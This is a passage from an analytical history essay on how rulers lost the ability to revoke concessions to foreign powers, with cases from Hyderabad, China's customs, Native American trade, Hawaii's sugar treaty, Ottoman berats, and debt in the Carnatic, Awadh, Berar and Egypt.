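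Dependence also changed how rulers treated their remaining forces. The Peshwa, head of the Maratha confederacy in western India, signed a subsidiary treaty with the British in 1802. When war broke out the next year, he failed to supply the troops and money he owed them. In March 1804 his ministers proposed that British soldiers help him destroy the leading families of his own state, which would otherwise have been an important source of troops. The ministers said these families had already refused to serve him, so his military weakness partly predated the treaty. Even so, a ruler who expects a foreign army to fight his vassals has less reason to settle with them.

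In Hyderabad the alliance bred suspicion. In 1808 a later Nizam, Sikander Jah, refused an invitation from the Resident, Thomas Sydenham, because of a rumour that the Company meant to replace the Nizam with his brother, according to *Empire of Influence*, the Asian Review of Books' review of Callie Wilkinson's history of the Residents. Even if the rumour was baseless, a ruler who depended on the Company's army for protection had good reason to worry about it. Henry Russell, a later Resident, came to believe that the British connection was a chief cause of Hyderabad's decay.

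Hyderabad is weaker evidence than the Carnatic that a ruler's loss of his own forces made a concession irreversible. The Nawab of the Carnatic tried to regain control of his defence, and records show the obstacles he met. The Nizam of Hyderabad may have accepted the alliance because he no longer had the forces to do without it, because he feared the Company, or because he thought its protection against the Marathas was worth what he had conceded.

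### The Chinese customs

The Chinese Maritime Customs Service is a better test of what happens when foreigners do skilled work from the start. In September 1853 rebels seized the walled city of Shanghai, and the government's customs house there stopped working. In 1854 the local Chinese authorities agreed with the British, French and American consuls that foreign inspectors would assess the duties on foreign trade. The system spread to other ports after 1858. Robert Hart, an Ulsterman, headed the service from 1863 until his death in 1911.

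Hart and his staff were employees of the Chinese government, and the customs service gave it a large and fairly reliable revenue. But foreigners held nearly all the senior posts, while Chinese staff worked mainly as clerks, interpreters and boatmen. China could still tax trade through its older customs houses, which went on collecting duties from Chinese junks, but it lacked Chinese officials with experience of running the new service.

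The imperial government began to change this in 1906, when it put the service under a Chinese board. Two years later it opened a customs college in Peking to train Chinese officers. Foreign control nevertheless grew after the revolution of 1911, when the foreign commissioners began to hold the revenue as well as assess it. They did this more to ensure that China's foreign creditors were paid than because China lacked skilled officers.

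The Nationalist government, which came to power in the late 1920s, began taking control of China's customs service before it could replace every foreigner who worked there. Between 1928 and 1930 the main trading powers recognised China's right to set its own tariff. In 1929 the government ended the routine recruitment of foreigners and opened more of the senior ranks to Chinese officers. The foreigners already in the service stayed on and collected the tariff that China had set. The last foreign inspector general, an American named Lester Knox Little, resigned in 1950, after the Communists had taken over the mainland offices and much of their Chinese staff.

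China therefore regained control of the tariff about 20 years before the last foreign head of the service left. Skills that Chinese staff had not developed probably slowed the replacement of senior foreigners, but they did not prevent China from recovering that control. It helped that the service had always belonged to China in law, so the government could promote Chinese clerks, keep the records and procedures, and let foreigners retire. The Nawab could not have absorbed the joint force this way, because its officers answered to the Company. Japan had also signed unequal treaties, but it built institutions under its own officials faster than China did.

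This was still a slow way to recover the skill. More than 40 years passed between the opening of the college and Little's resignation, although war and revolution account for some of the delay. A grantor that needs the skill within months, as Egypt did in 1956, cannot wait for a generation of clerks to be promoted.

### Firearms and trade goods in North America

Historians have often argued that European goods made Native American peoples dependent on the colonists who sold them. In this account, hunters who bought muskets, metal pots and cloth stopped making bows, pottery and hide clothing, and after a generation or two could not return to making them. These purchases were not concessions, because they gave nobody a right over territory or defence. But if the claim is true, people can lose skills without any treaty, through ordinary purchases that each buyer had good reason to make.

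Richard White's *The Roots of Dependency* (1983) compares how the Choctaws of the Southeast, the Pawnees of the Plains and the Navajos of the Southwest, who had once fed and clothed themselves, came to rely on outsiders for food and clothing. White gives less weight to the goods themselves than the usual account does. For decades the Choctaws traded with both the French and the British and used their rivalry to get good terms. They lost much of this leverage after France withdrew in 1763. Traders also sold them large amounts of liquor. Demand for it did not level off as demand for pots and guns did, and Choctaw hunters killed deer faster than the herds could recover.

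The other two cases offer even less evidence that trade goods caused dependence. Trade played a smaller part in the Pawnees' decline than disease, Sioux attacks and the loss of the bison. The Navajos supported themselves largely with sheep and goats until the 1930s, when the federal government forced them to reduce their herds. In White's account, dependence came mainly from the loss of the animals and land that the older skills required, so even a Choctaw hunter who remembered how to make a bow would have found few deer.

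In *Thundersticks* (2016), David Silverman accepts that many Native American peoples came to need firearms, because a tribe without them risked defeat or enslavement by neighbours who had them. Native gun owners learned to cast shot and make some repairs, but in two centuries they never developed the skill of manufacturing muskets or gunpowder. Silverman argues, however, that this dependence seldom gave any one government political control over them. Dutch, English, French, Spanish and later American traders competed for their business, and smugglers undermined most attempts at an embargo. Peoples such as the Seminoles and the Lakotas remained well armed until the United States subjugated them.

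White and Silverman disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by dependence. White asked whether a people could support itself, while Silverman mostly asked whether its need for guns stopped it from fighting the societies that made them. Both treat competition among suppliers as important. The Choctaws' position worsened when one of their two main suppliers left, while peoples with several sources of powder could quarrel with one supplier and keep fighting. When a people lost such access, its inability to make its own powder mattered a great deal. In the war of 1675 to 1676 against the New England colonies, the Wampanoags and their allies ran short of powder after Mohawk attacks helped cut them off from traders around Albany.

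The availability of a new tool was not enough to make people abandon an old skill. Plains hunters who owned muskets still used bows for bison, which worked better because a rider could shoot several arrows in the time it took to reload a muzzle-loading gun. Hunting this way kept them in practice with the bow without their needing to plan for running out of powder.

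## Local groups that profited from the concession

A grantor that has kept its soldiers and skilled officials may still be unable to take back a concession, because some of its own people would oppose its withdrawal. Chilean allies helped Kennecott recover its money, and Mexican parts suppliers gave foreign carmakers leverage over the government. Such groups are called constituencies, meaning that their income or status depends on the concession and they can make withdrawal politically damaging.

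### Why a few gainers can defeat many losers

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often get their way against large ones. Lobbying costs time and money, but its benefits go to everyone in the group, including members who did nothing. Suppose a policy is worth V to a group of n equal members, and lobbying costs c. A member acting alone comes out ahead only if:

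V / n > c

A group of 50 may easily contain someone who meets this condition, but in a group of several million, each member leaves the work to the others.

A concession can bring a few people large gains while costing everyone else very little. *Reciprocity* (Laughlin and Willis, 1903) gives figures from 1876, when the US Congress debated a treaty to let Hawaiian sugar in free of duty. Opponents on a House committee calculated that the Treasury would lose $456,777 a year and that the money would go to no more than forty or fifty people. Each of them would gain at least $9,000 a year, at a cost of about one cent to each of some 45 million Americans. The opponents had a reason to understate the number of people who would gain, and merchants, shippers and field hands also earned money from sugar. But even with ten times as many people, each would have had about $900 a year at stake.

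The imbalance often grows once the concession is running. The groups that gain can use their profits to win public office, borrow more or obtain a foreign government's protection, which all help them defend the concession.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

Ronald Robinson, a historian of the British Empire, built a theory of imperialism around such groups in *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972). Most earlier theories explained empires by what Europeans wanted, such as markets, investments or strategic ports. Robinson pointed out that Europeans rarely sent enough soldiers or officials to govern alone, so they relied on local chiefs, landlords, merchants and tax collectors, whom he called collaborators. Europeans offered them trade, office or protection in return for their help. But the collaborators also needed the support of their own society, and they lost it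 if they gave away too much. A foreign power that pressed them too hard could therefore destroy the influence it relied on.

In Robinson's account, foreign control lasts while enough local intermediaries find cooperation worthwhile. When they refuse or can no longer cooperate effectively, the foreign power must either leave or govern directly at much greater expense. He used this to explain why Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and why European empires ended once they ran out of people willing to work with them. He thought European settlers made ideal collaborators because they already wanted to trade with the home country.

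Some historians consider the theory close to a truism. Wherever foreign rule lasted, somebody must have cooperated with it, so the theory is hard to refute unless one can measure what the intermediaries gained. The word "collaborator" is also a problem, because it has suggested treason since the Second World War and it applies equally to a hired porter and a minister who signs away a port.

A more serious objection is that Robinson made conquest sound like a contract, when a chief who cooperates because soldiers will otherwise burn his village has little choice. *The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* presents imperialism as a response to disparities of power. On this account, when one side is much stronger, somebody will try to exploit the difference, and the motives are secondary. If that is right, local groups may simply join the stronger side.

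In *White Settler Colonialism and the Myth of Investment Imperialism*, Emmanuel criticised the traditional theories for overlooking the settlers. He regarded them as a third party whose interests differed from those of both the home country's capitalists and the colonised people.

A simple condition helps to separate these views. Let g be a group's income under the concession, a the income it could expect if it changed sides, and s the cost of changing sides, including any punishment. The group defends the concession while:

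g > a − s

Robinson's theory gives most weight to g and a. If force explains everything, only s should matter, and groups should change sides only when the balance of force changes. The sugar planters of Hawaii are a good test because their income collapsed in 1890 while the balance of force stayed much the same.

### Hawaii's sugar treaty

Hawaii was an independent kingdom whose planters needed the American market. Between 1850 and 1870 the United States charged a duty of 20 to 42 per cent on sugar, according to La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii*. Two attempts at a free-trade treaty had failed in the US Senate. In 1873 the American minister in Honolulu reported that Hawaiian officials, planters and merchants hoped to win a treaty by offering the harbour of Pearl River, now Pearl Harbor. Sugar interests helped to elect Kalākaua as king in February 1874, and he travelled to Washington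 later that year to promote the treaty.

The United States and Hawaii signed the Reciprocity Treaty in January 1875, and it took effect in 1876. It let Hawaiian sugar into the United States and most American manufactures into Hawaii duty-free. Hawaii also promised not to lease its ports to other countries or give them the same trading privileges. After seven years either side could end the treaty with 12 months' notice, so on paper it was easy to reverse. The American envoy to Hawaii evidently expected it to last, as HistoryNet quotes him saying that generous trade would "hold those islands with hooks of steel".

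The planters profited because Hawaii at first supplied only about 1 per cent of America's sugar. Most of the rest still paid duty, so the price to American consumers stayed as high as before. *Hawaii*, an early twentieth-century chapter on the sugar tariff, explains that Hawaiian planters sold at this price and kept the two cents a pound that other foreign growers paid in duty.

Hawaii's sugar exports to the United States rose from 21 million pounds in 1876 to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890. At two cents a pound, the advantage in 1890 was worth nearly $4.5 million, or about $50 for every resident of the kingdom, but few residents received much of it. An official statement of 1883 valued the sugar plantations at $15.9 million, of which Americans owned about 64 per cent and Hawaiians 4 per cent. The treaty also barred Hawaii from taxing its exports, which would have been the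 simplest way for the king to take a share of the planters' gain and spend it on his other subjects.

The sugar industry also changed Hawaii's population and food supply. Plantations employed 3,921 people in 1872 and 20,536 in 1892. Disease was reducing the native population, so the planters brought in Chinese, Portuguese and Japanese workers on contracts of several years. Native Hawaiians fell from about 91 per cent of the population in 1872 to 45 per cent in 1890. Hawaii also imported wheat, maize and meat that it could have produced itself, because sugar paid better.

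### The harbour and the new constitution

When the treaty's first seven years ended in 1883, many members of Congress wanted to abandon it. It was costing the Treasury about $3.6 million a year. Negotiators agreed on an extension in December 1884, but the US Senate added an article giving the United States the exclusive right to enter Pearl River and build a coaling and repair station there. University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *December 6, 1885* calls this provision controversial. The planters and their allies had considered offering the harbour in 1873, before the United States demanded it.

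Kalākaua opposed the demand. In July 1887 his opponents, backed by a militia called the Honolulu Rifles, forced him to accept a new cabinet and a constitution that took away most of his power. The constitution gave many American and European residents the vote, but to vote for the upper house, people had to pass a property or income test that most native Hawaiians could not meet. A pro-American government won the election in September, and in October the king approved the renewal, including the harbour.

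In *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, La Croix and Grandy (1997) argue that the treaty's ordinary operation had weakened Hawaii's bargaining position. The planters had invested in land and irrigation that would pay only if their sugar entered the United States duty-free. They therefore had more to lose in 1883 than in 1876, while the United States could do without its small trade with Hawaii. Because the treaty had a limited term, the United States could use this advantage to extract better terms at renewal.

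Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planter is considering spending 100 on an irrigation ditch. The ditch would earn him 15 a year with the treaty and 3 without it, and the same money would earn 8 a year elsewhere. Before he digs, the treaty is worth at most 7 a year to him. Afterwards it is worth 12 a year, because he can't get his 100 back. He will then accept worse terms to keep the treaty, especially if what is given up belongs to someone else, as the harbour did in the planters' case.

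In an obsolescing bargain, a host government gains leverage over a foreign investor, such as a mine owner, once the investment is built, because the government controls the land. The reverse was true in Hawaii, where a foreign government could gain leverage over local investors. The United States didn't need to own any of the planters' investment, because the value of an irrigation ditch on Maui depended on a tariff set in Washington.

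According to *Hawaii*, the United States did nothing at Pearl Harbor while the treaty lasted, so neither construction nor a garrison there kept the concession in place. Hawaii could have ended the treaty, and the grant with it, on a year's notice from 1894, but by then the people who profited from the treaty were running the country.

### The tariff of 1890 and the overthrow

The McKinley Tariff of 1890 removed the American duty on raw sugar from every country and paid American growers a bounty of two cents a pound. Hawaiian planters lost their advantage over other foreign growers and did not receive the bounty. The value of Hawaii's exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892. The US House of Representatives nevertheless passed a bill to keep the treaty in force, mainly for the sake of Pearl Harbor.

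In 1891 the American secretary of state, James Blaine, began negotiating a replacement treaty. According to Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, he offered to pay Hawaiian growers the same bounty as Americans if the United States could keep Pearl Harbor permanently and land troops to restore order, and if Hawaii informed Washington before making a treaty with any other country. Kalākaua had died in January, and his sister and successor, Queen Liliʻuokalani, rejected every term.

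In January 1893 the queen proposed a new constitution to restore some of the monarchy's powers. A committee of 13 residents, mostly of American or European descent, overthrew her with the support of the American minister after 162 sailors and marines landed from an American warship. The new government immediately asked the United States to annex Hawaii.

Historians disagree about whether the United States meant to cause any of this. La Croix and Grandy describe the tariff of 1890 as opportunistic, made possible by Hawaii's weak position. Castle replies that Hawaii hardly figured in the debate. McKinley had promised cheap sugar to western voters, and Blaine wanted a way to bargain with Latin American exporters. Castle's account of the tariff is more convincing, because Congress had much larger interests at stake than Hawaiian sugar. But Blaine's proposal of 1891 looks like an attempt to exploit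 the damage, even if nobody had planned it. Because Hawaii depended on the American market, the United States could harm it through indifference as well as ambition.

They also disagree about how badly the planters suffered. Castle writes that by the summer of 1892 the price of Hawaiian sugar had fallen below the cost of production. *Hawaii* contends that some profits survived and that the hard times mainly forced planters to give up their earlier extravagance. It notes that output held steady at around 300 million pounds a year. Steady output is weaker evidence of profit than it seems, because a planter who has already paid for his ditches may keep growing cane at any price that covers his running costs.

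Historians disagree most about motive. Julius Pratt argued in 1932 that the great planters did not lead the revolution and that several opposed annexation, which would end their contract labour system. *Hawaii* accepts that the planters were divided but still considers sugar the root of the movement. Andrade, in *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy*, traces the revolt of 1887 to years of political, economic and racial conflict under Kalākaua. Paige, in *Revolution, Imperialism, and the Hawaiian Monarchy*, objects that two polarised accounts of the kingdom's fall, one Western capitalist and the other Native Hawaiian, have served political causes more than historical understanding.

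The treaty probably explains who had the power to overthrow the monarchy better than it explains why they did so in 1893. Sugar had made a small group rich enough to challenge the crown, but they had other reasons to fear the queen's constitution, including that it would take away the political power they had won in 1887.

### Holding on without the United States

President Grover Cleveland took office in March 1893 and withdrew the annexation treaty. *Tentative Empire* explains that he wanted Hawaii to remain politically independent while depending on the United States economically and militarily. He refused to annex the islands and did not use force to restore the queen. The men who had overthrown her declared a republic in 1894. Royalists rebelled in January 1895, and the republic defeated them with its own forces.

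This is some of the best evidence that a local constituency can keep a concession in place without the holder's help. For four years the American president did not want the islands, yet the queen could not regain her throne or reclaim the harbour. The conspirators might have failed in 1893 without the American landing, but after that they had enough money, weapons and control of the government to stay in power by themselves.

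The losers also organised, but late. Somerville's *A Sweet Deal* notes that more than half of native Hawaiians signed a petition against annexation in 1897. Olson's argument gives little reason to expect 21,269 signatures from people who each had little influence over the outcome. National feeling can evidently overcome the problem he described, as it did when Iranian merchants and clerics united against a British tobacco monopoly in 1891. But the Hawaiians no longer had a government that could act on their petition. The annexation treaty stalled in the US Senate, but in 1898, during the war with Spain, Congress annexed Hawaii by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

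### Ottoman subjects under foreign protection

In the Ottoman Empire the sultan himself created a protected group. The capitulations, his grants of trading and legal rights to foreigners, let embassies and consulates employ local interpreters, usually Christians or Jews. Each interpreter received a certificate called a *berat*, which exempted him from certain taxes and gave him access to a consular court. By the eighteenth century many holders were merchants who had bought their certificates from ambassadors and did no interpreting. In 1785 the French traveller Volney put the price at 5,000 to 6,000 livres. These sales gave the ambassadors their own reason to defend the system.

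Older histories give very large numbers of protected subjects. Two often-repeated estimates are that Austria protected 260,000 people in Moldavia and Wallachia at the end of the eighteenth century, and that Russia had enrolled 120,000 Greeks by 1808. In 1793 the governor of Aleppo complained that his city had about 1,500 consular interpreters.

Maurits van den Boogert, a historian of the capitulations, checked claims like the governor of Aleppo's against the Ottoman government's registers. A 1793 count found that nine European countries protected only 247 certificate holders in the whole empire. France had the most, with 50, including 17 in Istanbul. The governor may have exaggerated because his officials were losing the tax, or he may have counted people whom the consuls protected without the capital's approval.

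The count of 247 understates how many people benefited. It leaves out Russia, and a certificate also covered the holder's sons and two servants. If each certificate protected five people, the total would be about 1,200. Consuls could also issue papers that never entered the Ottoman registers. These additions are still unlikely to bring the total for interpreters and their households to hundreds of thousands. The largest estimates, if they have any basis, probably refer to a different and much looser kind of protection.

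Van den Boogert also disputes that the certificates were a tool of European imperialism. The Ottoman government issued them, and several times in the eighteenth century it intervened to control who received them and reduce their number. Momdjian, in *The Levantine Merchant Consuls of Aleppo*, similarly finds that the government deliberately encouraged this trade and that both the empire and the protected merchants benefited. So in the eighteenth century the sultan could still partly withdraw the concession.

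The terms became harder to change as the empire weakened. A merchant with a certificate could ask an ambassador to take up his case, so a dispute over one man's taxes could become a quarrel with a European power. Muslim merchants without certificates and the taxpayers who made up the lost revenue had no comparable patron. But the protected merchants had no army and did not control the government. They depended on the embassies for political strength, whereas the Hawaiian planters had political strength of their own.

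### When the gainers change sides

From the early nineteenth century, the Ottoman government tried to win non-Muslim merchants back by selling them certificates that gave them tax and legal advantages similar to those of foreign protection. In the condition above, this raised a, the income a merchant could expect from changing sides. Some merchants accepted, but the sultan could not sell them an ambassador's help against his own officials, which became more valuable as European power grew. The protected merchants seem to have followed the stronger party more than they contributed to its strength. They could not prevent the Ottoman government from abolishing the capitulations in 1914, when the European powers were at war with one another.

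Laughlin and Willis thought that Hawaiian planters would probably never have sought annexation if the treaty had continued undisturbed, because it gave them the American market while leaving them free to import contract labour. After the tariff of 1890 reduced their income, many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation came to support it. The United States was no stronger relative to Hawaii than it had been a year earlier, so the loss of income better explains their change of position.

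The planters moved closer to the United States after it had cut their income, although Robinson's theory might lead one to expect that a holder who stops rewarding its local allies will lose them. By 1890, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Annexation of Hawaii*, 99 per cent of Hawaii's exports went to the United States. Neither the queen nor Britain could offer the planters another market of that size. A fall in a group's income under a concession helps the grantor only if the grantor, or a rival of the holder, can offer the group something better.

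Congress restored the sugar duty in 1894, which gave the planters back their advantage, but many still wanted annexation. They had learned that a single American law could ruin them, and the treaty could now be ended on a year's notice. Annexation made their access to the American market permanent, but it also restricted their labour supply, as they had feared. American law barred new Chinese labourers and in 1900 released the existing workers from their contracts.

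## Debt to the holder of the concession

When the Ottoman government abolished the capitulations in 1914, an agency run by its foreign creditors had been collecting some of its taxes for more than 30 years. The creditors gained this power because the empire could not repay its debts. In the invented example of the reversal-cost test, debt also finally made the concession too expensive to revoke.

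### How arrears become lost revenue

The trouble usually starts when a ruler promises the holder a fixed sum each year, perhaps for troops, while his income rises and falls with harvests, trade and war. In a bad year he borrows to cover the shortfall, often at a high rate because lenders doubt he will repay. When he can no longer keep up with the interest, he pledges the taxes of particular districts. If the money still comes in late, the creditor sends its own agents to collect those taxes.

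Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and spends 110. At the end of each year he borrows the missing 10 at 24 per cent, and the lender adds the unpaid interest to the debt.

| End of year | Debt | Interest due over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 37.8 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 56.8 | 13.6 |
| 5 | 80.5 | 19.3 |

In general, a yearly shortfall s borrowed at an interest rate r grows after n years to:

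s × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

The ruler has received only 50, and the rest of the debt is interest. At the start he could have balanced his budget by cutting his spending by 10. He now has to cut more than 29 to stop the debt from growing. At 6 per cent interest he would owe 56 after five years, and the yearly interest would be only 3.4. The same arithmetic applies to any borrower with a fixed bill and an uncertain income, including a company that borrows to pay for AI.

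Now suppose he pledges districts that yield 20 a year, enough to cover the interest. The old debt stops growing, but he has only 80 left to spend and still needs 110. If he borrows the missing 30 on the same terms, his new debt passes 80 in its third year.

The ruler can also refuse to pay, which the reversal-cost test ignored when it counted the whole debt. Let D be what he owes and P the harm he would suffer from defaulting, such as dearer loans, seized property or an invasion. Debt then raises the reversal cost by:

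min(D, P)

A ruler who owes 80 but would lose only 15 by defaulting is only weakly bound by the debt. That loss usually rises once the creditor collects the taxes. A ruler with his own collectors can default by keeping the money, but if the creditor's agents collect it, he must drive them out and may have to fight whoever protects them.

### The Nawab of Arcot's creditors

Muhammad Ali Khan, the Nawab of the Carnatic, whom the British called the Nabob of Arcot, owed the East India Company for the joint force, but he owed far more to Company employees who lent to him privately. Edmund Burke, an opposition politician, attacked these loans in the House of Commons in February 1785. In *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the Motion Made for Papers*, he said that the lenders of the debt the Nawab consolidated in 1767 had first charged 30 to 36 per cent, then 25, and finally 20. Whenever the Nawab fell behind,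 they added the unpaid interest to the principal.

The Company eventually ordered its servants to charge no more than 10 per cent interest. The Nawab feared that this would ruin his credit, so he added another year's interest at 20 per cent to the principal before the lower rate applied. The total came to £880,000, and Burke doubted that the Nawab had ever seen even £100,000 of it in real money. That is hard to believe if the debt consisted only of loans and interest, because £100,000 at 20 to 36 per cent takes seven to twelve years to reach £880,000, even if the borrower pays nothing. But Burke may have been right if, as he suspected, some of the bonds were bribes or presents recorded as loans.

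Burke also read out a letter from Madras describing how arrears to the Company became private debts. The governor, who kept the Company's cash, would press the Nawab for an overdue payment. A banker friendly with the governor then gave the Company his notes for the sum and entered them as ready money. The Nawab paid the banker 2 or 3 per cent a month until the taxes of the pledged districts came in, and the governor made sure nobody needed the cash before then. The banker therefore earned interest without lending anything, and the participants shared the profit. Burke admitted the letter was not on record and asked the House to take his word for it.

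The £160,000 loan of 1777, which the Nawab took to pay the arrears of troops he had agreed to dismiss, is better documented. He explained in a letter of March 1779 that the lenders had given him notes payable in four months instead of cash. He could not dismiss soldiers he had not paid, so he kept them on and owed both their wages and the interest. Nearly two years later the lenders had still not paid all the arrears. Meanwhile they were collecting the taxes of districts he had assigned to them, and Burke concluded that they had paid him with his own money. The Nawab's manager in one province reported that the creditors' agents took all the revenue of the assigned districts and that the troops there were owed seven or eight months' pay.

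The Nawab had a motive to blame the lenders, because he was explaining to the governor why his army was still so large. The lenders' defenders said the lenders had proved their payments before the Mayor's Court in Madras. Burke replied that an earlier group of creditors had complained that they could not sue there because the judges were creditors too.

In 1784 Pitt's government recognised the Nawab's private debts without the inquiry that its own India Act had ordered, and set aside Carnatic revenue to pay them. It fixed the 1777 loan at £294,000, the original sum plus seven years of simple interest at 12 per cent. A much larger debt, also consolidated in 1777, had appeared in the accounts at anything from £1.4 million to £2.4 million, and nobody had given the Company's directors a list of the creditors. In 1781 the creditors' agents had offered to give up a quarter of much of this debt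 and all future interest, but the government restored the quarter and added interest.

Burke had reasons to be biased. He had lost office in 1783 when his party's India bill failed, and his kinsman William Burke was an agent for the raja of Tanjore, the Nawab's enemy. Edmund Burke blamed the creditors for the Nawab's plans of conquest, but Wibulsilp finds that the Nawab had always wanted Tanjore. Later investigations do support Burke's suspicion of the debts. After the Company annexed the Carnatic, commissioners examined about £30 million of newer claims against its rulers and accepted less than a tenth.

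The debts also helped the Nawab for a time. He promised many of his British creditors generous rewards if Tanjore fell, so they had a reason to support the expedition. The Madras council told the directors that he had come to believe his creditors could overrule them, and Burke thought he was right, because the creditors had acquired many votes in the Company's shareholder meetings. But the creditors he depended on could collect only if the Company remained powerful in the Carnatic, so they had no interest in helping him dismiss its army.

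### Awadh and Berar

Awadh, a rich state in northern India, lost territory without first falling into debt. It had been an ally of the Company since the mid-1760s and paid for Company troops. A treaty of 1798 set the payment at 7.6 million rupees a year. The governor-general, Wellesley, then sent more troops, which Awadh's ruler, Saadat Ali Khan, did not want, and the yearly bill rose to about 13 million. Saadat Ali had largely kept up his payments, but he told the Company's Resident that he might not be able to continue. Wellesley treated this warning as a reason to demand land. In November 1801 Saadat Ali ceded about half his state, with a revenue of about 13.5 million rupees, to the Company in place of the yearly payment.

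Wellesley had both set the bill and stationed the army that made it dangerous to refuse, so Awadh is better evidence for force than for debt. Its later history supports this reading, because it eventually made little difference who owed money to whom. In 1814 and 1815 Saadat Ali's successor lent the Company 20 million rupees for its war against Nepal. The Company repaid half by giving him land taken from Nepal, but it kept the territory ceded in 1801. It then annexed the rest of Awadh in 1856, citing misgovernment. Abbott (2017), in *Household, Family, and State*, argues that British officials had learned to treat the state of Awadh as separate from its ruling family, which helped them justify removing the family.

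Hyderabad followed the four steps more closely. In 1800 the Nizam had ceded land to pay for one force of Company troops. A second force, the Hyderabad Contingent, was formed around 1812 under British officers, also at the Nizam's expense. According to Indian Culture's *Economic crisis of the Nizams*, Nizam Sikander Jah paid for it by borrowing at very high interest from William Palmer & Co., a banking firm in Hyderabad. The Company intervened and the firm collapsed, but the Nizams kept falling behind on payments even after spending some of their personal wealth on the troops.

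By 1853 the Nizam owed the Company more than 4 million rupees. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, had admitted in an official minute that the treaty of 1800 did not oblige the Nizam to maintain the Contingent in peacetime, but still insisted on payment. In May 1853 the Nizam assigned the Company the cotton-growing province of Berar and some smaller districts, which together yielded about 5 million rupees a year. The treaty left sovereignty with the Nizam, although Indian Culture calls the assignment a permanent cession. The Company was to pay the Contingent and the interest on the debt, give the Nizam accounts, and hand over any surplus.

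In 1860 Britain cancelled what remained of the debt and returned some of the districts, including the Raichur Doab. It kept Berar to pay for the Contingent, and the Nizam gave up his right to see the accounts. This made the pledge much harder to end, because he could no longer show that the province was yielding more than the troops cost. In the 1870s his minister, Salar Jung, offered to deposit enough capital to pay for the Contingent permanently, but the British refused.

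In 1902 the viceroy, Lord Curzon, persuaded the Nizam of Hyderabad to lease Berar to Britain in perpetuity for 2.5 million rupees a year. The rent was higher than the surplus the Nizam had usually received from the province, so he gained some income by giving up his claim to it. His successor asked for Berar back in the 1920s and failed, and no outside court could hear such a claim. The Chamber of Princes wrote in *The British Crown & the Indian States* that Indian rulers had complained in 1918 that the Government of India was often both a party to a dispute and its judge.

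Debt explains how Britain obtained Berar better than it explains why Britain kept it. After cancelling the debt, Britain held the province for more than 40 years before it had a perpetual lease. The Nizam could not safely expel the British while their troops were stationed in his state, and they did not want to return a profitable province.

### Debt as a way to obtain land

The Company's directors had ordered their servants not to make the loans that entangled the Nawab of Arcot, but the United States government at one time hoped that its neighbours would fall into debt. In *To Governor William H. Harrison Washington, February 27, 1803*, a private letter to the governor of the Indiana Territory, President Thomas Jefferson set out a plan for acquiring Native American land. He expected game to become scarcer and Native people to take up farming, which would leave them with forests they did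 not need. Government trading houses would sell them goods at cost, so that private traders, who had to make a profit, would withdraw.

In a letter to Harrison about Native Americans, Jefferson wrote that he would be "glad to see the good and influential individuals among them run in debt". He had observed that once they owed more than they could pay, they became willing to settle by ceding land. The influential individuals would owe the money, but the land supported many other people, who would lose it too. Jefferson told Harrison to keep the letter secret, especially from the Native Americans.

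Jefferson also wanted Harrison to hurry because France was about to take over New Orleans, and he expected Native peoples to resist further cessions if they hoped for French protection. He evidently thought that debt gave the United States less leverage over people who could turn to another power. The Choctaws had similarly bargained better while France and Britain competed for their trade.

In 1805 the Choctaws ceded more than 4 million acres in the Treaty of Mount Dexter. The United States agreed to pay $50,500 plus a yearly sum, and $48,000 of the $50,500 went to merchants and traders the Choctaws owed. Their main creditor was a private British trading firm, one of the competitors Jefferson wanted his trading houses to drive out. The treaty therefore shows that debt could lead to a cession, but not that government credit had created the debt. Jefferson also remarked in the letter that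 the United States had only to "shut our hand to crush them", so the Choctaws had reason to fear American force as well as their creditors.

### Egypt and the Ottoman Empire

The khedive Ismail, who ruled Egypt from 1863 under the nominal authority of the Ottoman sultan, borrowed heavily in Europe to build railways, canals and palaces and to pay interest on earlier loans. By 1876 Egypt's debt had grown from about £3 million to more than £90 million. Much of this money never reached him. The largest loan, in 1873, added £32 million to the debt but brought in only about £20 million, because the bankers issued it at a steep discount.

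In November 1875 Ismail sold Egypt's shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government for just under £4 million. He had already signed away the dividends until 1894, so he had to pay Britain 5 per cent a year on the purchase price until then. The sale kept him solvent for only a few months. In April 1876 he suspended payments on part of the debt, and in May he set up a commission, chosen by European governments, to receive the revenues pledged to the bondholders. By the end of the year a British and a French controller were supervising Egypt's income and spending.

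In 1878 Ismail had to accept a British finance minister and a French minister of public works. To save money, their cabinet put about 2,500 army officers on half pay while still owing them wages, and some of the officers attacked the prime minister and the finance minister in the street. Ismail dismissed the Europeans in April 1879. In June Britain and France had the sultan replace him with his son Tewfik. A law of 1880 reserved about half of Egypt's revenue for its creditors.

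Discontented officers under Colonel Ahmed Urabi joined landowners and others who wanted a constitution. Early in 1882 Egypt's assembly claimed the right to vote on the half of the budget that did not go to the creditors. Britain and France objected because their controllers supervised that half as well. In July, a month after riots in Alexandria had killed dozens of Europeans, the British fleet bombarded the city. British troops defeated Urabi in September. Britain said it would withdraw them soon, but the last did not leave until 1956.

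Historians disagree about whether the bondholders caused this occupation. Contemporary critics such as Wilfrid Scawen Blunt said they had. Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher, in *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), argued that British ministers acted reluctantly because order was collapsing near the canal, Britain's route to India. A. G. Hopkins replied in 1986 that the canal was in no danger until Britain attacked, and that officials had exaggerated the disorder to protect Britain's trade and investments. The prime minister, William Gladstone, had more than a third of his portfolio in Egyptian bonds.

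Two facts count against the simplest version of the bondholder argument. Urabi's supporters promised to honour the debt, and France, whose citizens had also invested heavily in Egypt, refused to join the invasion. But the debt had put European controllers inside the Egyptian government, and without them a vote on the Egyptian budget would hardly have alarmed the British government. Even if the cabinet was thinking mainly of the canal, the debt had created much of the crisis.

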